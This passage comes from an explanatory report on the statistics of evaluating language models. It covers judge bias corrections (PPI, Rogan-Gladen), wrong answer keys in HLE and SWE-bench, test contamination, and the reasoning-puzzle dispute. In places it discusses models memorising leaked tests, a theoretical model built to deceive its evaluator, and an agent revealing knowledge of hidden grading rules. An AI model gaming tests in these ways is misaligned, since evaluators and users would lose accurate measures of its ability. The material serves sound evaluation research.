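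Applying one correction to both scores would enlarge the false gap. The evaluator needs a separate calibration set for each model, with enough wrong answers to measure specificity. A random sample of 200 answers from a model with 80% accuracy contains only about 40 wrong ones. With 40 from each model, the difference in specificity would have a standard error of nearly 9 points, so the evaluator could probably detect a difference of 20 points but not one of 5. Hiding the models' names and showing the grader only the final answers also help, where the task allows it.

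Using several judges can reduce bias toward models related to a judge. For one test of office work, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges, with one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It assigns each check to one judge from the panel and keeps that assignment for every model it tests. A panel does not remove a bias that all three judges share, such as one toward long answers.

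### Combining machine and human grades

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the average without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator takes four steps:

1. Have the machine mark a large number of answers, n.
2. Choose another m answers at random, and have both the machine and people mark them.
3. On those m answers, subtract the machine's average mark from the human average.
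4. Add that difference to the machine's average on the n answers.

If Ŷ is the machine's mark, Y the human one and p̂ the machine's average on the n answers, the estimator is

θ̂ = p̂ + (1/m) Σ (Yⱼ − Ŷⱼ),

and its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + Var(Y − Ŷ)/m.

Suppose an automatic grader accepts 80% of 1,000 answers. On another 200, it rejects 8 that people consider right and accepts 4 that they consider wrong. People therefore accept 4 more of those 200 answers than the grader does, a difference of 2 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 80% to 82%. The standard error of this estimate is 2.1 points, compared with 2.7 using the 200 human marks alone. People would have to mark about 320 answers to get the same precision without the grader.

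Plain PPI gives the machine's marks full weight even if they are poor. A refinement called PPI++ chooses a weight λ:

θ̂ = Ȳₘ + λ(p̂ₙ − p̂ₘ),

where Ȳₘ is the human average on the m answers, and p̂ₙ and p̂ₘ are the machine's averages on the two sets. Setting λ to 0 uses only the human marks, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The best value is the covariance of the human and machine marks, divided by the variance of the machine's marks and multiplied by n/(n + m). In the running example this is 0.64.

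The table compares the methods for the grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, using the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The comparison uses 1,000 answers with only a machine mark and 200 with both kinds of mark.

| Method | Standard error, true accuracy 82% | Standard error, true accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
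| Human marks only | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| PPI | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |
| PPI++ | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |

For the stronger model, the first two corrections are worse than ignoring the automated grader, because the model makes so few mistakes that the grader's errors outnumber them. PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader's marks less weight. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. They also prove that, for right-or-wrong marks, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

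PPI is at a disadvantage to Rogan-Gladen when the calibration answers come from a different source than the test answers. Lee and colleagues examined calibration sets in which the share of right answers differed from that in the test. Their simulated judge would mark 60% of test answers right when the true accuracy was 50%. If 75% of the calibration answers were right, the judge would wrongly accept as many of them as it wrongly rejected, so PPI would make no correction and give 60%. Rogan-Gladen would still recover 50%, provided that the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets.

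PPI++ is therefore the better choice when people can mark a random subset of the test itself, which is also the safest design. Rogan-Gladen is useful when the evaluator has only an older calibration set, but a new model may make subtler mistakes that the judge catches less often. The subset must be random because sending people only the answers that are difficult for the judge would bias the basic PPI estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes extensions for samples that depend on earlier results.

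### When a judge saves human labor

With unlimited machine marks, PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human marks alone, where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine marks. For the grader in the example and a model at 82% accuracy, this factor is about 2.9.

Judges of open-ended answers can be much less useful. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers 68.34% of the time. If the judge's errors were symmetric, the models were evenly matched and there were no ties, the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human votes would be about 0.37. Combining 1,000 human votes with unlimited verdicts from the judge would then give an estimate only as precise as one from about 1,160 human votes alone.

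Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human marking on Chatbot Arena and found that human marks alone gave a smaller variance than any corrected judge, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to improve on human marks alone. These comparisons used the Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses human marks only to estimate the judge's error rates. PPI++ also uses them as direct evidence of the model's accuracy, so in large samples its variance should be no larger than that of human marks alone.

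The strongest models present a more general obstacle. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) cites a paper titled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data". The limit in that title applies when the judge is no more accurate at marking than the tested model is at answering. For example, suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a judge marks 80% of its answers correctly, its only errors being right answers that it rejects. Each human mark used with the judge is then worth at most 1.6 human marks used without it. A judge that only compares a final answer with an answer key has an easier job, and can be far more accurate than the model it marks if the key is right.

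### Wrong answer keys

An error in the answer key causes the same grading mistake on every run. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

Errors in the answer key matter most when models are close to perfect accuracy. Suppose two models answer 95% and 99% of questions correctly. If 10% of the keys are wrong and neither model ever matches a wrong key, they will score 85.5% and 89.1%. The weaker model makes five times as many mistakes, but its observed error rate is only a third higher. If it shares the key's mistake on half of the flawed questions, it will score 90.5% and overtake the better model. A paired test would count this as evidence that the weaker model is better, because the test assumes every mark is correct.

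Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) illustrates how hard it is to write a reliable answer key for expert questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a set of 2,500 difficult multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes an early cleanup in which the makers removed errors that the public had reported for a reward, but many errors remained.

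*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts checked each question, several models attempted it eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. The team approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. One flawed question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. The task was to give the acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The answer key put the rate below 100% because of rounding differences in the hardware, but in theory it is 100%.

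Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but some repairs affected only the published explanation, which plays no part in scoring, so fewer than 73% had wrong keys. The scores better show how much the flaws mattered. The table lists four of the models, each run five times per question on the text-only part of the test. "Flawed questions" are those whose wording or key the team changed.

| Model | All questions, before → after | Flawed questions, before → after |
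|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |

For most models, the gain on the whole test was about 26% of the gain on the flawed questions, which suggests that about a quarter of the questions were flawed. The ceiling of the original text-only test may therefore have been between 75% and 80%, and errors among the unsettled questions would lower it further. The repairs did not change the order of these models on the whole test, but they reduced Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the flawed questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

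The gains may be somewhat exaggerated because the team used models' answers to help find and repair errors. The team was more likely to notice a wrong key when the models' answers differed from it, so the corrections would tend to favor the models.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created HLE, have since produced newer versions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* presents HLE-Rolling, which is continually corrected, as a replacement once models reach the original's "noise ceiling". HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported HLE-Diamond scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for GPT-6 Astra. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, so the gap came entirely from the knowledge half, where Claude scored 58% and GPT-6 scored 50%. By Wang's rule, 8 points on 500 questions is about 3.6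 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. Artificial Analysis does not estimate how many errors remain in the answer key, so HLE-Diamond's noise ceiling is still unknown.

### Faulty tests of code

Coding benchmarks use automatic tests as the answer key, and these tests can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

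The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation, which occurred in 35.5% of the audited tasks. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

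OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass those and the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress. But models can exceed that limit if they have seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

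An audit of failures finds correct answers that the tests rejected, but not wrong answers that they accepted. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests to find wrong answers, and found that about one in five SWE-bench solutions that had passed the original tests were wrong. At that rate, an 80% score would include 16 points from wrong solutions. These could roughly offset the points lost when strict tests reject correct solutions, but the balance may differ between models.

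OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice on July 8, 2026, a date given in Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken, so OpenAI put the overall share at about 30%. The best models had nevertheless reached 80.3%. They could exceed 70% partly because some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common problem.

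### Finding the errors

An evaluator can estimate an answer key's error rate by having experts check a random sample of questions. If they find 5 wrong answers in the key among 100 questions, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is 2% to 11%. If they find none, the sample gives only an upper limit. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new variants of mathematics problems, reports an audit in which every item passed. For the 209 generated variants, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. Because some variants share the program that computes their answers, *VeRA* also counts each of the 149 families once, which raises the limit to 2.0%.

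A more efficient way to find as many errors as possible is to check the questions where strong models agree with each other but not with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance that used 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys, which is 1.2% of all the questions tested. This is a minimum, because the method misses wrong keys when the models make the same error as the key or disagree with each other.

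A model's high confidence in an answer marked wrong can also be a sign that the answer key is wrong. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the flawed HLE questions, the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy much better, so some of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

If a question is flawed, the evaluator should remove or repair it for every model and then mark all the answers again. Checking only the answers that one model got "wrong" can raise its score but never lower it, which gives that model an unfair advantage. The experts who mark a calibration set should work out the right answers without relying on the answer key. If they copy a faulty key, the grader will appear accurate, and neither Rogan-Gladen nor PPI will correct the error.

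## Testing with questions the model may have seen

A score can mislead, even when every answer is graded correctly, if the model's training data included the questions or their answers. Researchers call this overlap *contamination*. An outside evaluator can rarely rule it out, because developers train models on text from much of the internet, where people post benchmarks and discuss the solutions.

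The usual interval for generalized accuracy assumes that the test questions are a random sample from the population and that the developer built the model without them. Under these assumptions, the model's expected score on the test equals its accuracy on the whole population. If the test is contaminated, meaning that the developer trained the model on the test questions, the model may do better on them than on the rest of the population, and its score would then overestimate generalized accuracy.

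Suppose a model would get 60% of new questions right but has memorized the answers to 30% of a test's 1,000 questions. Its expected score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. The 95% confidence interval around that score is about 69% to 75%, which excludes the model's 60% accuracy on new questions. The 72% correctly measures accuracy on this benchmark, but a paired comparison would tend to rank the model above one that has seen none of the questions and gets 68% of new questions right.

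### What an evaluator can learn from a leaked test

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can still find out when the developer may have used the test questions. The theory describes a game between Lauren, who builds a model, and Evelyn, who evaluates it. Both receive the same random sample of n questions with the correct answers. Lauren can use the sample, and anything else, to build any model. Evelyn sees only the model's outputs on the n questions and must estimate its error rate on the whole population of questions.

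Evelyn's method has to meet two conditions. Let ê be her estimate, err(f) the true error rate of model f, and e(n) a margin that depends on the size of the sample:

- Completeness: the average over samples of max_f [ê − err(f)] is at most e(n).
- Soundness: the average over samples of min_f [ê − err(f)] is at least −e(n).

Soundness means that Evelyn does not understate the error rate by more than the margin, and completeness means that she does not overstate it by more than the margin. She needs both, since an evaluator who always reported an error rate of 100% would be sound but useless. The maximum and minimum are inside the average because Lauren chooses her model after seeing the sample. Evaluation is possible if some method makes e(n) shrink to zero as n grows.

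Evaluating a model from its outputs alone is difficult because the model may have memorized the test. Two models could both answer every question in the sample correctly, while on all other questions the first is always right and the second is always wrong. Evelyn sees identical outputs, so she has to give both models the same estimated error rate. If 90% of users' questions are missing from the sample, the true error rates are 0% and 90%, and any single estimate is at least 45 points off for one of the models. Talwar uses this construction to prove that evaluation from outputs alone works only if a limited number of questions accounts for nearly all of the population.

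Talwar calls such a population *amenable*. For every number t, some set of at most t questions covers all but at most a share a_t of the population, and a_t approaches zero as t grows. Everyday words are an example. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 1,000 different words make up nearly three quarters of the text, and 100,000 make up nearly 99%. An evaluator could therefore use a moderate number of words to test a system that reads English aloud, even if its developer had trained it on all of them.

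Every population of written questions is technically amenable, because the possible texts form a countable list. In practice, the number of questions needed to cover most of the population matters more. That number is far too large for original mathematics problems, which people rarely ask twice in the same words.

### The evaluation method and its cost

For amenable populations, Talwar gives a method that works whatever Lauren does:

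1. Evelyn splits the sample into two batches and records the model's answer to each question in the first.
2. She goes through the second batch. If a question also appears in the first, she marks the recorded answer.
3. If it does not appear there, she counts it as wrong, however the model answered it.
4. Her estimate is the share of the second batch that she counted as wrong.

The share of new questions in the second batch estimates how much of the population the first batch failed to cover. When users mostly repeat themselves, this share is small and the pessimistic marking in step 3 has little effect. When nearly every question is new, the estimate is close to 100% and is useless to Evelyn. She can make the same comparison on logs of real questions to check whether a population repeats itself enough for the method to be useful. A more elaborate version estimates the coverage from the data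 and gives valid upper and lower limits for any population, though they may be far apart.

Suppose k questions cover all but a share γ of the population, and each question has one right answer. Talwar's Theorem 4 guarantees an error of at most 3α + γ, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, from

n = k ln(k/δ)/α + 2[k ln(1 + 1/α) + ln(2/δ)]/α²

samples. With 100 possible questions and α = δ = 0.05, the first term is about 15,200 and the second about 246,500. Evelyn would therefore need about 262,000 samples to estimate the error rate to within 15 percentage points with 90% confidence. With fresh questions, which Lauren could not have used, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the same guarantee from ln(2/0.1)/(2 × 0.15²), or about 67.

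The 262,000 is an upper bound, so fewer samples may be enough. For right-or-wrong marks, a more direct calculation lowers the bound to about 1,640. Lauren can exploit only the difference between how often each question appears in the sample and how often users ask it, and with 100 possible questions this difference shrinks quickly as the sample grows. But Talwar proves that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to k, while the number of fresh samples needed does not. Lauren could build a model that fails on exactly the questions that are underrepresented in the sample.

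The theory also shows that memorization is sometimes harmless. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot, whose users will often ask how much a monthly pass costs. The question may appear many times in the training data, but a memorized right answer serves the user as well as any other. Removing the question to avoid contamination would make the test less representative.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond exact repetition. Talwar cites a finding that more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks. But prompts within a task differ, so a model that has memorized one may fail on another.

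The impossibility result concerns guarantees that must hold even if the model was designed to deceive the evaluator. Most developers have no reason to build such a model, and Talwar leaves open whether a realistic restriction on the developer would make evaluation easier. A leaked test may still rank models in roughly the right order. Talwar notes that image-recognition models scored noticeably lower on fresh images than on old benchmarks, but their ranking hardly changed.

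### Checking the model with further questions

If Evelyn can obtain fresh questions with correct answers, the ordinary formulas apply again. Correct answers are often expensive, so Talwar also considers an evaluator who has the leaked test and some fresh questions without answers, and who can ask the model anything. In a few subjects, this evaluator can check, without asking a leaked question, whether the model can answer it.

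In one example, the task is to tell whether certain positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd or even number of ones. The positions are the first and third, and the leaked test includes the string 1010, whose answer is "even". Evelyn picks a random string, such as 1100, and flips each digit of 1010 where the random string has a one, which gives 0110. She asks the model about 1100 and 0110. The right answer to both is "odd", and two odd numbers add up to an even one, so correct replies give her the answer for 1010. She can repeat this with other random strings and take a majority vote. Memorizing the test does not help the model, because each string she asks about is random.

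Computer scientists developed this procedure, called a *self-corrector*, to check programs. Evelyn compares the corrected answers with the key to the leaked test to learn whether the model's underlying rule is right. She then gives the model new strings and counts how often its direct answers differ from the corrected ones. Together, the two error rates give an upper estimate of the model's true error rate. The estimate is close to the true rate if the model nearly always follows a rule of the right kind.

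Even with unlimited questions to the model, Evelyn still needs part of the answer key. For strings of length d, that means about d labeled examples, because several rules would fit a smaller set equally well. The method also requires a known mathematical relation between the answers to different questions, and nobody has one for medicine or tenancy law. Talwar calls shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question "somewhat reminiscent" of self-correction, but shuffling only tests whether the model depends on the order of the options.

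### Practical remedies and the access they need

Most evaluators of reasoning models therefore need fresh questions, or at least evidence about how much contamination has affected the old ones.

| Remedy | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Newly written questions | Ordinary use of the model, and people to write and check questions | May differ in difficulty from the old ones |
| Altered old questions | Ordinary use of the model, and the old test | The changes may make questions harder |
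| Asking the model to reproduce the test | Ordinary use for some versions, a base model for others | A failure to reproduce proves little |
| Tests based on token probabilities | Token probabilities, which reasoning models rarely provide | Often unreliable after further training |
| Sequestered test | An operator who can run the model and keep the questions secret | Outsiders cannot inspect the questions |

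A lower score on new questions can mean either that the model had seen the old ones or that the new ones are harder. To separate the two, the evaluator needs a reference that contamination could not have affected, such as human test-takers or a model released before the old test. If M is the score of the model under suspicion and R that of the reference,

excess drop = (M_old − M_new) − (R_old − R_new).

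Suppose the question-by-question difference between the two models has a variance of 0.165, as it did for models A and B earlier. With 1,200 old and 1,200 new questions, the excess drop has a standard error of √(2 × 0.165/1,200), or 1.7 points. With 30 of each, the standard error is 10.5 points, so the excess drop would have to be at least about 21 points to be significant.

### New questions that imitate an old test

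The best-known comparison of this kind uses GSM1k, a set of 1,205 grade-school mathematics problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues introduced it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) and designed it to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark from 2021. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. A second group solved them without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the answers differed.

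Three checks compared the difficulty of GSM1k with that of GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two language models that predate GSM8K scored about the same on both sets. The timed test involved only 14 people, so it could not have detected a modest difference in difficulty.

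The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, which is at least four standard errors for tests of this size. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, but the leading models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. This is better evidence than the timed test that the two sets of problems are similar in difficulty, because harder problems should have lowered the leading models' scores too. However, the effect would be small for models already scoring close to 100%. The affected models had not merely memorized answers. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

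Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which required access to token probabilities. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one model with a large drop assigned the text a relatively low probability. Contamination is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

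Mathematics contests supply new questions every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. On AIME 2024, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected from their 2025 results. The excess was much smaller on the less prominent HMMT. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that small models did worse on newer contests.

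These results suggest contamination but do not prove it for most of the models. The two AIME contests have only 30 problems each. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, every model would appear contaminated, so seeing the same pattern in many models adds little evidence. The evidence is stronger for QwQ-Preview-32B, whose excess was about 40 points, far above that of other models on the same problems.

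Even a new contest may contain problems that are already online in a similar form. Balunovic and colleagues found eight such problems in AIME 2025, but most were easy and they did not affect the overall results.

In a smaller comparison, *FIRE-Bench* (2026) asked AI agents to rediscover published scientific findings, and grouped 40 tasks by difficulty and by whether the finding appeared before the model's training data ended. An agent using GPT-5 scored 38.6 on older tasks of medium difficulty and 31.7 on newer ones, but on hard tasks it scored 18.2 on older ones and 22.5 on newer ones, so it had no consistent advantage on older tasks. But with so few tasks in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a ten-point effect.

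### Keeping the questions new

A new test goes out of date when developers train the next models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MathArena team now replaces its questions regularly. A language model drafts questions from recent mathematics papers, a person checks them, and the team retires each edition of the test after three months. An edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes a day of human review. Models can use a computer for calculations but have no internet access, because the source papers contain the answers.

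Dekoninck and colleagues report that scores on editions from before and after a model's release are "almost always very consistent", which suggests that large contamination effects are rare on their tests. The August 2026 edition had only 57 questions, so the standard error is about 5 points for a model with 80% accuracy. A single comparison between editions therefore could not detect a small effect.

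Tests with newly written questions can still fail to detect the effects of training on similar material. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, which pose the same problem as a test question in different words or supply the method for solving it. They found at least one for every problem in the coding benchmark MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces. Published methods for removing test questions from training data, all used together, removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

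The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half the model had not seen. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data, accuracy on unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. However, the benchmark related to MuSR was so hard for Olmo 3 that the model scored close to chance, and a real improvement might not have shown up in its score.

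The model's score would therefore not drop on a fresh set of questions in the style of MuSR. That score would be a valid estimate of its accuracy on questions of that style, but not of its reasoning in general. To support a broader claim, an evaluator needs new questions in other formats and from other sources.

### Altering the old questions

Changing the names, numbers or wording of an old question takes less work than writing a new one, and templates like those behind GSM-Symbolic can do it automatically. The method works well against simple memorization. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Models trained on about 100 or more copies scored very highly on the original problems. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy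 fell to that of uncontaminated models, which was close to zero.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also reduced the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one unlikely token can interrupt a memorized solution. Not every such drop is a sign of contamination, since temperature affects clean models too.

These models had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost no mathematics without memorization. The results for Olmo 3 suggest that larger models can learn a method from a leaked question and apply it to an altered version. A model may therefore have been trained on the original questions even if its score stays the same when they are reworded.

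A drop in score on altered tasks can also be ambiguous. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on 89 programming tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE and on altered versions of them from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Familiarity with the original tasks may have helped the models, or the altered tasks may be harder. The two drops differ by only 2.5 points, too little on 89 tasks to suggest that familiarity helped one model more than the other. Results from people, or from a model older than DeepSWE, would help to show whether the altered tasks are harder.

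### Looking for traces of the test

An evaluator can also look for direct signs that a model has seen the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four *base models*, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text and reference answer, and none of this text was in the input.

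Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the coding benchmark HumanEval in this way, including a spelling mistake, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%, respectively. Reproducing long passages word for word is very strong evidence of exposure. But the method requires access to a base model, which companies that sell reasoning models rarely offer.

The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last. This correction is too severe to estimate ability. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still earn credit, so the model got about 86% of those right. On HumanEval, it solved all six remaining problems. The model may have memorized some of the remaining questions without reproducing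 them, so the 86% does not measure its ability on unseen questions either.

Some probes need only ordinary use of a model. *From Small to Large* (2026) showed models the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%. A model with enough medical knowledge might infer some questions from their options, so the test needs newly written questions as a control, which the study included. The reconstruction rate was on average 7.8 points higher for questions the models had answered correctly than for the others, but easier questions may also be easier to reconstruct.

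An agent can also reveal knowledge of a test's hidden grading rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used an automatic judge to look for mentions of Terminal-Bench 4.0 rules that appeared in neither the instructions nor the model's earlier tool results. Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned at least one such rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi-K3. The comparison matters because a capable model can guess some rules, and the judge can make mistakes. Evaluators can run this check only if enough of the agent's working is visible.

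Statistical tests based on token probabilities look for text to which the model assigns suspiciously high probability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that ten detection methods, many of this type, often did little better than chance once reasoning models had gone through later stages of training. A negative result from such a test is therefore not evidence that the model has not seen the questions.

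### Tests that developers never see

In a sequestered test, the questions are secret and only the operator can run them. NIST launched a program of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026 and describes it as voluntary testing on "blind data" (NIST, 2026). According to Defense One (2026), researchers contribute datasets that are not public, developers submit models, and the first evaluations were due to start in August. The program initially covers models that interpret images, with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it is not yet a general test of reasoning.

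Keeping the questions secret restores the independence that the usual formulas need, but only while they stay secret. If a model runs on its developer's servers, testers have to send the questions there, as Zhang and colleagues did when they sent GSM1k to several companies. They thought companies typically do not train on such data, but they held back some finished problems in case the rest leaked. Talwar points out that a hidden test can also leak through repeated use, for example when a developer submits many versions of a model and keeps the best.

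Outsiders also cannot check a secret test for wrong answers or unrepresentative questions. The operator can partly address this by publishing retired questions, as the GSM1k team promised to do. Keeping questions secret doesn't make them representative. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports NIST's warning that AITE's first results come from few datasets and may not predict performance in other applications.

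## Inferring reasoning ability from right and wrong answers

Even when the grading is correct and the questions are new, an accuracy figure does not identify the process that produced the answers. Suppose solving a word problem requires a correct plan and correct arithmetic. Model A always plans correctly but makes an arithmetic mistake on 20% of problems. Model B calculates perfectly but chooses a wrong plan on 20%. Both score 80%. Testing them on 10,000 problems would measure that score to within 0.8 points but still not distinguish them. Giving both models a calculator would distinguish them, because A's score would rise to 100% and B's would stay at 80%.

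Inferring reasoning ability from right and wrong answers raises a problem of *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the ability, or construct, that it is named for, such as "mathematical reasoning". A score understates this ability if a model loses marks for copying or arithmetic errors in otherwise sound arguments, and overstates it if the model earns marks by guessing or memorizing answers. The evaluator has to identify the other explanations that predict the same score, and then find a test on which the explanations predict different scores.

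### A collapse on four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The paper set off a long dispute.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
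| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line, using slides and jumps | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is present | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, and o3-mini at two effort settings. The researchers made 25 runs at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

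Ordinary language models did as well as or better than the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, accuracy fell to or near zero for all of them. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning text, although they had most of their token limit left. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

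### Objections and replies

Some of the largest puzzles had solutions longer than the models' output limit. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates ten tokens per move, so a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. The limit cannot explain the failures at 8 disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models choose to stop early, and cites a run in which the model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short. But Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move in an 8-disk answer typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255. Stopping early would leave an answer incomplete but would not introduce an illegal move, so it does not seem to explain most of the failures.

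Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat. The original paper had counted the models as failing these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles too, and replied that the models mostly failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Another objection is that the models could not use tools. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always succeeded, though he acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave o4-mini access to Python. It solved a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a four-person boat, after its simulation exposed a mistake in its first plan. Without tools, it had declared some much smaller, solvable puzzles impossible. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning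 model, also had Python but submitted an invalid solution to the 20-pair puzzle. These were individual conversations, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens.

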